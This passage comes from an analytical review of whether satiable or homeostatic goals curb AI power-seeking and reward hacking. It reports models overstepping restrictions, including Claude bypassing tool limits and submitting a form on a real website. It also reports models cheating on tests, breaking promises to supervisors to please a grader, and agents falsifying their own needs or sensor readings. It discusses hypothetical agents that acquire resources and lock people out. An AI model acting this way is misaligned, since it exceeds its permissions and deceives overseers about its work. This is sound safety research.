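The critic doubted that training would produce a capable agent with such modest aims, and pointed out that people pursue money, power and security well beyond their needs. The defender asked what would push one of an agent's many drives above all the others. Neither had evidence from trained agents, and human behaviour is mixed evidence, since some people never stop seeking more and others retire early.

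An agent that accepts any sufficiently low risk is a satisficer, and Armstrong argues that satisficers may be as dangerous as maximisers. His example is an agent with the goal of making the expected number of paperclips at least 9, which it meets once it is 90% sure of having made ten. If the agent can rewrite its own code, it can also meet the goal by becoming a maximiser, because a maximiser would do at least as well by this measure as an agent that sometimes settles for less. Becoming a maximiser is the easier option if the direct plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple. The argument is therefore most troubling for a lazy satisficer, which looks for the plan that takes the least effort.

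Readers objected that a satisficer has no reason to become a maximiser if it already expects to reach its threshold. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would also let it reach the threshold, so the agent's goal doesn't rule this out. One reader then described a case in which becoming a maximiser is the only acceptable choice.

Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 9 clips appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8 clips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, which it can refuse and get 10 instead. The satisficer would accept the 9 because that meets its threshold. Its expected winnings before the toss are therefore 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below the threshold. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and get 10, so its expected winnings would be 9. To meet its threshold, the satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximiser before the coin lands. A satisficer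 that could commit to a whole strategy in advance wouldn't need to rewrite its code, but it would still refuse the 9 clips, as a maximiser would.

In Armstrong's example, more paperclips are always better. A satisficer whose goal is exactly 100 has no reason to become something that makes as many as possible, because any surplus would count as error. It could still become something that maximises the probability of having exactly 100, since that would meet its limit on risk if any strategy could. Such a successor might build a fortress to protect the 100 paperclips.

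In 2015 Armstrong wrote that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. The threshold determines which plans are good enough, but not which of them the agent will choose. If the agent judges plans only by the expected number of paperclips, the acceptable plans include a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is 10.

### Theorems about resources and power

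Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, also warn that a satisficer could meet its threshold by building a powerful sub-agent. They mainly argue that agents with very different goals will tend to acquire resources, because resources are useful for almost anything. Their model divides the universe into regions. The agent's resources determine what it can do in each region, and its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. The agent always chooses the best strategy available.

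Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one of the regions, but could collect resources there without a net loss. The first theorem shows that at least one of its best strategies involves taking them. The second shows that if the extra resources make a strictly better outcome possible elsewhere, all its best strategies involve taking them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. If the agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible outside one region, it will burn almost all of that region, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to change into 1s.

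A satiable goal changes the result. Suppose the agent wants exactly 100 1s in the regions it cares about and has 97. It burns three digits for energy and changes three 0s to 1s. After that, more energy can't improve the outcome, so the second theorem no longer applies. The first theorem still applies, because burning the rest of the neglected region wouldn't make the outcome worse, and so some of the agent's best strategies burn it while others leave it alone.

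The model is deterministic, so the agent knows that its 100 1s will stay 1s. If 1s sometimes turned back into 0s at random, an energy reserve would make the goal more secure, and the agent would again have a reason to burn more.

A third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. It still takes the resources if they gain it more elsewhere than it could lose in the region. An agent whose goal is nearly satisfied has little left to gain, so a small concern for the region can be enough to stop it. For example, an agent that has 100 clips and can reduce its expected loss by only 0.11 points will leave a neighbour's field alone if it would lose more than 0.11 points by digging it up. An agent that wants unlimited clips might need to care about the field much more before it would leave it alone.

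*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent maximises utility. In its simplest example, Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximiser survives under four of the six assignments. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to survive under two assignments and has an even chance under the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

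Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every goal that leads the agent to a smaller set of outcomes has *n* rearrangements that lead it to a larger set, and no two goals share a rearrangement, then at least *n* times as many goals lead the agent to the larger set as to the smaller one. An agent can usually reach more outcomes if it stays alive and keeps its options open, so most goals lead it to do so. They prove that this holds for satisficers, for agents that choose partly at random and even for agents that pick the worst outcome.

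The theorem is very general because it depends mainly on counting outcomes. Averaged over the six arrangements, the maximiser and the satisficer both survive two thirds of the time, and so does an agent that ignores its goal and picks an outcome at random. The theorem also weights every rearrangement equally, whereas designers choose goals deliberately. Most rearrangements of "exactly 100 clips" would give the highest utility to some arbitrary outcome and wouldn't be homeostatic goals.

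Suppose instead that a designer can choose only a target between 1 and 1,000 clips, and the agent can make 900 with the machines it has. If the agent ignores small risks, only a tenth of the possible targets give it a reason to get more machines. The theorem applies to a restricted set of goals like this one only if enough of the rearranged goals are also in the set.

Turner and Tadepalli accept that their result doesn't apply to systems that aren't retargetable. An ordinary thermostat is nearly such a system, because its dial can change the temperature it holds but can't make it do anything else. Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change to the rewards for collecting items could make it leave. An algorithm that explores well can learn to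 leave when the rewards make that worthwhile.

### More disturbances need more responses

Ashby's law of requisite variety (1956) gives a more direct reason why holding something steady can take power. Suppose the weather can cool a 20-degree room by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 degrees, and a heater can warm it by certain fixed amounts.

| Amounts the heater can add | Temperatures with the best choice of setting |
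|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 18, 16, 14, 12, 10 |
| 0 or 6 | 20, 18, 16 |
| 0, 4 or 8 | 20, 18 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 | 20 |

If the same response to two different disturbances always produces two different outcomes, as it does here, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With six kinds of weather and two settings, there must be at least three temperatures. Holding one exact temperature in all six therefore takes six settings.

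A thermostat with too few settings lets the room get cold, but a planner can foresee the problem and look for more ways to respond. If it also has to deal with power cuts, broken windows and theft, it has reasons to obtain a generator, spare glass and some influence over the people nearby. It could also prevent some disturbances, for instance by locking out people who might open a window.

A controller needs fewer different responses to keep a variable within a tolerance band than to hold it at an exact target, even though both goals are fully attainable. If any temperature from 18 to 22 degrees is good enough, for example, three heater settings work as well as six.

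### Finite tasks in practice

Today's AI systems sometimes take unacceptable actions to complete tasks with a clear end. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude worked around restrictions on data or its own tools, exploited a software flaw and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. In a September assessment of more serious incidents, the company found that its models kept to their assigned exercises but were willing to take harmful actions to complete them.

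These models didn't have homeostatic objectives, so the incidents don't test Pihlakas's design. The incidents also differ from the paperclip fortress case, in which an agent goes to extremes to protect what it has already achieved. The models overstepped while still trying to finish. A satiable goal offers little restraint at that stage, since an agent with no clips can still gain 10,000 points by making 100.

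According to the IANS news agency report *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Anthropic responded by restricting some kinds of internet access during testing. These restrictions limit what a model can do while pursuing a task, whether or not the task has an end.

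## Whether attainable targets prevent reward hacking

Suppose a designer rewards a paperclip machine according to the number on a counter. The machine can score well on this proxy in two ways that defeat the designer's purpose. It can over-optimise, pushing the reading so far that it no longer reflects what the designer wants. It can also take a shortcut, an easier way to produce a good reading, such as running the same clip past the counter 100 times. An attainable target is a good defence against over-optimisation, but it often doesn't prevent shortcuts.

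### Pushing a proxy too far

Suppose a company wants its AI system to write useful explanations, and it rewards the system for the number of examples in each one. A few examples help, but too many obscure the point, so we model the usefulness of an explanation with *x* examples as 20*x* − *x*².

| Examples | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0 | 75 | 96 | 100 | 75 | −125 | −300 |

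An explanation's usefulness rises with the number of examples up to 10, then falls. A system that maximises the number of examples will write 30 if it can, which is much worse than giving no explanation at all. If a more capable version can write 300, the usefulness is −84,000. A system whose target is exactly 8 examples writes 8, even after it becomes able to write 300. With a well-placed target, the damage from this kind of reward hacking doesn't grow with the system's abilities.

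The other kinds of goal are less reliable. With a bounded reward such as *x*/(*x* + 10), a maximiser still writes 30 examples because each one adds a little. If the goal is "at least 8", 8 and 30 examples score the same, so the outcome depends on how the system breaks ties.

The target also has to be well chosen, since a target of 25 gives a usefulness of −125. A designer who knew the curve could choose 10, but in practice nobody knows it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the point where pursuing a proxy starts to undermine its purpose can't be located in advance, and that strong optimisation will probably go past it. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation itself. A low target is a sensible precaution here, because 5 examples provide three quarters of the maximum usefulness. But the designer still needs some idea of the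 scale to know that 5 is a low target and 25 isn't.

Curves like this one appeared in experiments with language models in 2023. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one model as a "gold" judge in place of people and trained other models to imitate its scores. They then optimised answers against these imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one that the imitation scored highest, the gold score was close to

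*d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the model's usual answers, and *α* and *β* are constants. With an *α* of 20 and a *β* of 1, this is the curve in the table.

### Shortcuts on pass-or-fail tasks

Suppose a programming system earns 1 point if its code passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. This reward is bounded and satiable, since no result scores higher than a pass. Honest work passes 60% of the time. The system can game the tests, for instance by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. This passes 95% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.60 and 0.95, so a maximiser games the tests.

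Changing the shape of the reward, for example by squaring the error or capping the reward, will not alter this choice as long as a pass is worth more than a fail. If a pass is worth *a* and a fail is worth *b*, the advantage of gaming is 0.35 × (*a* − *b*), and such changes affect only *a* and *b*.

A satisficer may do no better. If it accepts any plan with at least a 50% chance of passing, it may choose either the honest plan or the gaming one. If it requires a 90% chance, only the gaming plan is acceptable, so a high threshold can rule out honest work.

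An attainable target removes the incentive to cheat only if honest work reaches the target at least as reliably as cheating does. If honest work passes 99% of the time, a maximiser has no reason to switch to a trick that works 95% of the time. The designer can also check for cheating and penalise it. But if gaming gains 0.35 points on average and the checks catch only a tenth of gamed solutions, the penalty must exceed 3.5 points to outweigh the gain, since 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35.

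*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models programming tasks that are impossible to complete as instructed, so they can pass the tests only by cheating. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set, even with instructions worded to discourage it. More capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

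Other studies use tasks that a system can complete without cheating. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents one set of tests and holds back another to detect systems that do well only on the visible tests. The tasks range from small file parsers to operating-system kernels. The paper also cites a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

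*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports rates of confirmed violations in five sets of tasks for AI agents. Among models released before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the rates generally rose from one release to the next. Because the rates also depend on how many loopholes each task contains, the paper treats this rise as a description of the results rather than a property of the models.

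These studies show that a maximum score the system can reach is not enough to prevent cheating. They don't show whether pass-or-fail scoring makes cheating more or less common, because none of them compares different shapes of reward.

### Falsified perceptions

Shortcuts are a particular problem for Powers's account, in which a system controls its own perceptual signal. If the system can change that signal without changing the world, it can also remove the error that way.

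The planner from the earlier example minimises 50 × *e*² + *o*², with a reference value of 20 degrees in a room that would be at 10 without heating. The lowest cost it can achieve by heating is 98.0. Suppose it can also hold a small lamp next to the thermometer, which adds 1 to the cost and raises the reading by 10 degrees. If the planner calculates its error from the reading, using the lamp without heating gives an error of zero and a total cost of 1, so it will use the lamp and leave the room at 10.

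An ordinary thermostat would never corrupt its own temperature signal, because it controls only the heater. A system that reorganises itself, as Powers described, might do so, because its random changes stop once the intrinsic error is gone, whether the last change warmed the body or corrupted the signal.

The planner could instead calculate the error from the temperature it predicts for the room. Using the lamp would then leave an error of 10 degrees, so the planner would heat the room. However, this requires a model that distinguishes the room's temperature from the thermometer's reading. It also departs from Powers's theory, because the planner chooses by a predicted state of the world rather than by its current perception. If training rewarded good readings, the reward would not have favoured this planner over one that used the lamp.

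Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the general problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined ideal agents with access to a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to produce any observation. An agent that maximises reward programs the box to show the highest reward. An agent with a goal that it can reach only once also uses the box if the goal is defined by what it observes, so making the goal satiable doesn't help. The exception was an agent that seeks knowledge, because invented observations teach it nothing about the world.

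### A homeostatic agent with a reset button

Metoyer tested falsified needs in the grid worlds where agents had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Each agent had three needs that started at 0.5, so the drive, which was the sum of their squares, started at 0.75. Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Taking this action at the start earned the full 0.75 at once. The action tampers with an input to the reward, the need levels, but leaves the formula unchanged.

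| Task | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 71 of 80 training runs | 2 of 80 |
| Key, locked door and ball | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The agents could have earned more reward by solving the task than by only pressing the button. However often an agent presses the button, it can't earn more from its needs than the starting drive of 0.75. Pressing once or twice and then solving the first task would have earned at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts. The trained agents earned about 0.7.

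The bounded reward had therefore made tampering less rewarding than the task, as intended, but the learning algorithm failed to find the better behaviour. At the end of training, the agents' choices were still close to random. In the runs where needs grew slowly, they pressed the button on 6% to 10% of steps, compared with 14% for purely random choices. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six.

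A likely explanation is that the resets removed the rewards for useful steps. An agent whose needs are near zero gains almost nothing by picking up a key or opening a door, so it gets little guidance towards the goal. This can't fully explain the failures, though, because in one set of runs 11 of 20 agents solved the task with no needs at all, while only 1 of 20 did with needs they could reset. All 20 agents solved it when they had the same needs but no reset button.

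A large enough penalty for pressing the button restored performance on the task. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 agents solved it, and with a penalty of 0.1 or more, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep tampering at 0.1. But the penalty was unusually easy to apply because Metoyer had built the only way to tamper, and designers can't penalise a form of tampering that nobody has thought of.

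Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, asked whether a reward chosen by automated search would be more robust. The search trained agents on 240 different sets of needs and kept the sets that helped them learn. Agents with one of the winning sets solved the key-and-door task in 20 of 20 runs, but in only 4 of 20 when Metoyer added a free reset. The reset was absent during the search, so the search could not select against this failure.

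These were small agents in simple grids, all trained with the same algorithm, and a different learner might find the behaviour that earns more. But the results make it harder to rely on the cap alone. A cap limits what an agent can gain by falsifying its needs, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to do anything else.

A language model can also game a capped rating that it gives itself. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, asked a small model to rate each of its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the rating as the reward. The 60 runs went in very different directions. Some models began to claim feelings, and one learned to describe its answer as "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this a toy project, and the model already rated itself highly before training, but it illustrates that a maximum score means little when a model rates its own answers.

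### Many perceptions at once

A defender of homeostatic goals can reply that organisms have many perceptions, and that falsifying all of them is harder than falsifying one. If an agent has a 50% chance of falsifying each of ten independent readings, its chance of falsifying all ten is about one in a thousand. A room's actual temperature affects the heating bill, the condensation on the windows and what the people in the room say about it, as well as the thermometer.

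This helps if the readings are independent. Metoyer's experiment had three needs, but one action reset them all. One action could also change the readings of ten sensors that report through one cable or store their readings in one file. The number of perceptions matters less than the number of separate places an agent would have to interfere with.

The cost of falsifying the readings matters too. If the planner in the earlier example had ten thermometers and each needed its own lamp, falsifying them all would cost 10, still far less than the 98 it would cost to heat the room. The designer would need about a hundred thermometers, or a lower-cost heater, to make heating the room the better choice.

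An agent might also falsify only some of its readings. Suppose nine of its needs are 1 unit short and the tenth is 10 units short because no honest action can meet it. If errors are squared, the nine needs together add 9 to the total error and the tenth adds 100. The agent gains most by falsifying the tenth reading, and it can then look after the other nine needs properly. To an observer, it would seem almost entirely well behaved. Making every target attainable by honest means would remove much of this incentive, though the agent might still falsify whichever readings were easiest to change.

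Language-model training offers some evidence on combining several measures. Designers usually score answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Reviewing earlier work, Fu, Zhao and colleagues note in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) that using several reward models together reduces over-optimisation, but that errors the models share can persist. Models trained on the same data can be expected to share errors, so if one overrates an answer, the others often will too.

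### Capped rewards in language-model training

Fu and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of bounded and unbounded rewards in language models. They took a 2-billion-parameter model already trained on examples of good answers and trained it further to get high scores from a reward model. The reward model gave the better of two answers the higher score about 70% of the time. They then used another language model to judge whether the new answers were better than the starting model's.

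When training used the raw score, the score kept rising while the quality of the answers collapsed. After one pass through the data, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate against the model it started from was only 0.1%, and its answers were more than twice as long.

The simplest remedy was a fixed ceiling, so that any score above 5, for example, counted as 5. This is a satiable reward, and lower ceilings reduced the collapse. Fu and colleagues' own method is smoother. It takes the margin *m* by which an answer outscores a reference answer from the starting model and gives a reward of

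1 / (1 + e^(−*m*))

The reward is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function of the margin. A margin of 0 gives a reward of 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88 and a margin of 5 gives 0.993. Doubling the margin from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007. The reward is therefore bounded but not satiable, because a larger margin always gives slightly more.

| What the training rewarded | Win rate against the starting model |
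|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid, measured from a high reference score | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the margin over a reference answer | 70.8% |

The clipped score is bounded at any given moment, but it did as badly as the raw score. This may be because its ceiling rises with the average, so the model can always raise the ceiling by scoring higher. However, the limits of the rescaled score also move, and that method worked. A bound is evidently not enough, and how the reward approaches it matters a great deal. Another bounded curve, which was nearly flat at first and then rose abruptly, also led to reward hacking.

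Fu and colleagues' explanation has more to do with stable learning than with a satisfied model. Their main training method uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. Very large rewards make the critic's estimates unreliable, and the model then changes too much in response. The sigmoid helped less with a method that has no critic, which supports this explanation. One of the four base models they tested didn't collapse even with the raw score.

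The cap also did little to improve the best model that training produced. A designer using the raw score could get one nearly as good by stopping training at the right moment. But with the sigmoid, quality stayed high for much longer, so the timing mattered less. This helps because judging the right moment requires some measure of quality other than the score.

The sigmoid also cannot correct a reward model that ranks answers wrongly, because it always rises and so preserves their order. If a flattering but wrong answer has a margin of 5 and a correct one has a margin of 2, their rewards are 0.993 and 0.88, so the wrong answer still gets the higher reward. The curve does reduce the pressure to find ever more extreme answers.

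None of these rewards penalises a score for being too high, so none of them is homeostatic. The closest approach is *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), by Ted Moskovitz and colleagues. They combined several reward models, estimated the score above which each one stopped being a useful guide, and trained the language model to keep each score within that limit. The weight on each reward model changed during training according to how far its score was from the limit, much as an organism's needs become more or less urgent. This improved the results, but finding the right limits requires a separate measure of quality, so the method doesn't escape the problem that Maier and colleagues raise.

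### How training produces reward-seeking

The agents discussed so far were either assumed to maximise their reward or failed to learn. But a trained model needn't reason about its reward at all. It may solve a programming problem because it has learned to write good code, or because it has learned to work out what the grader will accept. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

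Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and a second copy on documents describing the reverse. They used documents because a model that reads about the grader in its instructions may recognise that it is being tested.

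Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A similar trend appeared across 14 sets of coding tasks, where the conflict was over harmless style choices such as which quotation marks to use. In an open model that others had trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model.

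It is not yet clear how general this is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no effect. The two models differ in much more than the amount of reinforcement learning, so both results could be right.

Two recent frameworks address why such a trait would spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology. In its toy model, the average level of a trait changes at each step by

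Cov(*ω*, *s*)

where *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, *ω* is the relative weight that training gives the answer, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. The trait doesn't have to cause the success. It spreads as long as it accompanies the answers that training strengthens.

Gaming the tests can spread even when the reward is capped, if it succeeds more often than honest work. Suppose training weights each attempt in proportion to its reward, which never exceeds 1 in the pass-or-fail example. If 10% of attempts game the tests at first, and gaming passes 95% of the time while honest work passes 60%, the average reward is 0.635. Gaming's share then rises to 0.095/0.635, or 15%, after one round. It reaches 53% after five rounds and 92% after ten.

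Suppose the reward is an open-ended score. Honest work always scores 10, and 1% of attempts use an exploit that scores 1,000. After one round, the exploit's share rises to 50%. If the designer caps the reward at 10, honest work and the exploit earn the same and the share stays at 1%. If the designer penalises scores above 10, the share falls. Changing the shape of the reward therefore makes a large difference when the exploit's advantage is a higher score, but none when its advantage is a better chance of passing.

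Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* considers one possible pressure, training variety. In its toy model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and with enough variety, reward-seeking dominates even if it starts out very rare.

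If a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one of them gets strengthened in about 1% of attempts, while a habit of working out what the grader will accept can help in all of them. This advantage remains whether the graders reward as much as possible of something or exactly the right amount. A model trained on 100 tasks with attainable targets could still do well on all of them by learning to work out what each grader checks.

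However, changing the reward would change what a reward-seeking model does. If the grader marks down anything over 100 paperclips, the model has no reason to make more, but it still has a strong incentive to produce whatever the grader will count as 100, even if that isn't 100 actual paperclips.

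## How AI systems perform when asked to hold variables steady

The simplest way to give a language model a homeostatic goal is to put the goal in its instructions. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose did this with two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both could usually hold one variable steady. With two variables, they often pushed one far past its target, sometimes after dozens of competent steps.

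### Four tasks in text

Each task was a simulation of 100 steps, and each model attempted each task ten times. At every step the model received the current numbers, gave a whole number for each resource and then received the rewards for its choice. The history of the run stayed in the model's context (the text it can draw on) and never came close to filling it.

| Task | What the model chose | What it should have aimed for |
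|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | How many potatoes to harvest from a stock that regrows | A steady harvest that the stock can support |
| One homeostatic variable | How much to eat | A level close to the target |
| Two homeostatic variables | How much of each of two resources to consume | Both levels close to 100 |
| Two open-ended objectives | How to divide up to 10 units between them | Roughly equal totals, because returns diminish |

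In the homeostatic tasks, each variable also changed randomly at every step, by −1 on average, so the model had to keep adding to it. Deviations within a tolerance band carried no penalty. With two variables, each had its own reward, and the instructions were to "optimise for the best rewards", with no rule for combining them.

Claude and GPT-4o mini rarely failed when they had one variable to hold steady, but they did worse on the sustainability task. Claude harvested too much, which slowed regrowth, though it never wiped out the stock. GPT-4o mini let the stock build up and then took too little. In one run it ended up harvesting 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in a repeating cycle. The stock stayed at 20 even after a harvest of 4, so taking 4 every time would have produced a third more food and kept the harvest steadier, as the instructions asked.

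When given two open-ended objectives, both models tended to choose one and abandon the other. In one run, Claude gave all 10 units to the first objective from step 11 to the end and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that Claude mostly succeeded once they added to the instructions that balancing the totals was beneficial.

GPT-4o mini still failed with the same hint. In one run, it began with a split of 5 and 5, then moved one unit per step from one objective to the other. It reached 0 and 10 at step 6 and repeated that split until the end, when the totals were 125 and 1,105. If the rewards were logarithmic, another unit of the neglected objective would have been worth nearly nine times as much as one of the favoured objective.

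### Two variables at once

The most extreme failures came from GPT-4o mini in the task with two homeostatic variables, A and B. In one run, it kept both close to their targets for about 40 steps, then began consuming more of B although B was already high enough. B ended 227 above its target of 100. In another run, B was 48 above its target at step 62. The model consumed almost none of it for the next few steps, and the excess fell to 31. It then consumed 5 units of B at almost every step, and B ended 131 above target.

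In a third run, B was already about 300 over when the model began raising its consumption by 5 units at a time.

| Step | A consumed | B consumed | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 309 |
| 32 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 327 |
| 33 | 0 | 25 | 7 | 354 |
| 47 | 0 | 85 | 2 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | 10,984 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 10,978 |

The model kept variable A under control throughout. A was 6 units short after step 99, and the model consumed exactly 6 at step 100. The model could therefore still detect and correct a shortfall, even when the other variable was almost 11,000 units too high.

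In the published example from Claude, the model answered only with 0 or 7, so it met a shortfall of 2 with 7 units, and B drifted to about 15 above its target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that both models drove one variable far past its target, but only GPT-4o mini's published runs show excesses in the hundreds or thousands.

### How much the design explains

A very simple rule would have handled this task: consume exactly the shortfall, and nothing when the variable is at or above its target. This is a controller with a gain of 1 that can't produce a negative output. It would remove every shortfall but couldn't remove an excess, because the simulation didn't allow negative consumption. The random changes in the published runs range from −7 to 5, so a few increases in a row could leave even this rule 10 or 15 over target. Claude's excess of 15 is therefore weak evidence of failure, but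 random changes can't plausibly explain an excess of 227.

The design explains why mistakes lasted. A variable that falls by an average of 1 per step needs about 227 steps to lose an excess of 227, and the run had only 100. But the design doesn't explain why the model kept consuming. When B first began to climb out of control in that run, it was 8 too high, and holding back for about eight steps would probably have fixed it.

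Consumption itself also earned some reward, alongside the penalties for being off target. A model that gave too much weight to that reward and too little to the penalties would overconsume, though the total reward still favoured staying near the target. Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, notes that the rewards turned negative as the runs went wrong and that the models ignored this.

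Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't regard the failures as true specification gaming, or reward hacking, because the action that scored best was also the one the designers wanted, and the models that went wrong scored badly.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected runs and their raw data, but no aggregate scores. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, defends this choice on the grounds that averages hide the failures. Runs go wrong at different steps, and the runaway variable is sometimes A and sometimes B, so the average of several lopsided runs can look balanced. That is a good argument against averaging the runs, but not against counting how many of the ten failed. The paper establishes that runaway consumption happens and what it looks like, but without such a count it gives no failure rate to compare with other models.

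### Why the models drifted

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four possible explanations. The first is that the models imitated their own earlier answers. A language model predicts text by continuing patterns, and after 50 steps its past answers make up much of what it reads. It may then continue the pattern of those answers instead of following the instructions, for example by repeating an answer that was right when the variable was low even though the variable is now high.

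The published numbers fit this well. In the third run, GPT-4o mini's consumption of B rose in steps of 5, as if it were continuing a number sequence. In the run that ended 227 over, the model's last ten choices for B were 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3, although the right choice was 0 every time.

The second explanation is that models fall back on maximising when they are uncertain, because reinforcement learning treats more reward as better unless a designer specifies otherwise. Pihlakas and Kuriakose contrast this with control systems, which have "too much" built in. The runs resemble runaway maximisation overall, but the individual choices don't fit it. The supply of resources was unlimited, so a competent maximiser could have requested a million units at once. Instead, requests rose to 325 in steps of 5 or, even less consistent with maximising, counted down from 10 to 3.

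The third explanation is that developers may train models on a weighted sum of objectives, which often favours concentrating on one of them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that a 2022 Anthropic paper weighted helpfulness and harmlessness linearly. Such training could explain the runs where two open-ended objectives competed for the same 10 units. It explains the homeostatic runs less well, because looking after A took nothing away from B in those runs, and even a plain sum of the two homeostatic rewards is highest when both variables are near their targets.

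The last explanation is that long, repetitive interactions gradually shift a model's internal state towards erratic behaviour. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this with boredom or fatigue in people, but warn against taking the comparison too literally. Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business, provides related evidence. Pihlakas and colleagues note that every model had some runs that went badly wrong, and that the failures had no clear connection with the context filling up. However, those models forgot orders and misread delivery schedules, which is ordinary confusion rather than a drive towards one objective.

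In a later version of the abstract, Pihlakas and Kuriakose favour self-imitation as the explanation. Its main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that a model holding one variable steady also builds up a history of its own answers, yet rarely shows runaway behaviour. Why the problem appears only with several objectives "remains an open question".

Several experiments in Pihlakas's plan could distinguish between the explanations. The most useful one is probably to hide the history and show the model only the current state, which is all the information it needs to choose well. If the failures disappeared, the history must have been causing them. If the model still added to a variable that was 200 over its target, a built-in tendency to maximise would become a much more plausible explanation.

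A second experiment would insert a few steps of overconsumption into the history of a new run. Self-imitation predicts that the model will keep overconsuming even though the run is short, whereas gradual drift predicts trouble only after many steps, even if all the earlier answers were correct. Researchers could also relabel the rewards as penalties, or remove them, to see whether the word "reward" encourages maximisation. To test the training explanation, they would have to train copies of one model with different ways of combining objectives.

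There appear to be no published results from these experiments and no published rerun of BioBlue on a 2026 model. Pihlakas's list of posts, which runs to July 2026, includes neither. Both tested models were small and inexpensive even when new, so current models may well hold two variables steady for 100 steps. This would be easy to check because the code is public and each task is only about 250 to 300 lines long.

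### Similar goals in a grid world

BioBlue grew out of a more elaborate set of tests, *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, which Pihlakas started with Joel Pyykkö and revised in November 2025. In these earlier tests, an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares to find what it needs. The tests have eight main environments, plus a warm-up in which the agent collects as much food as possible.

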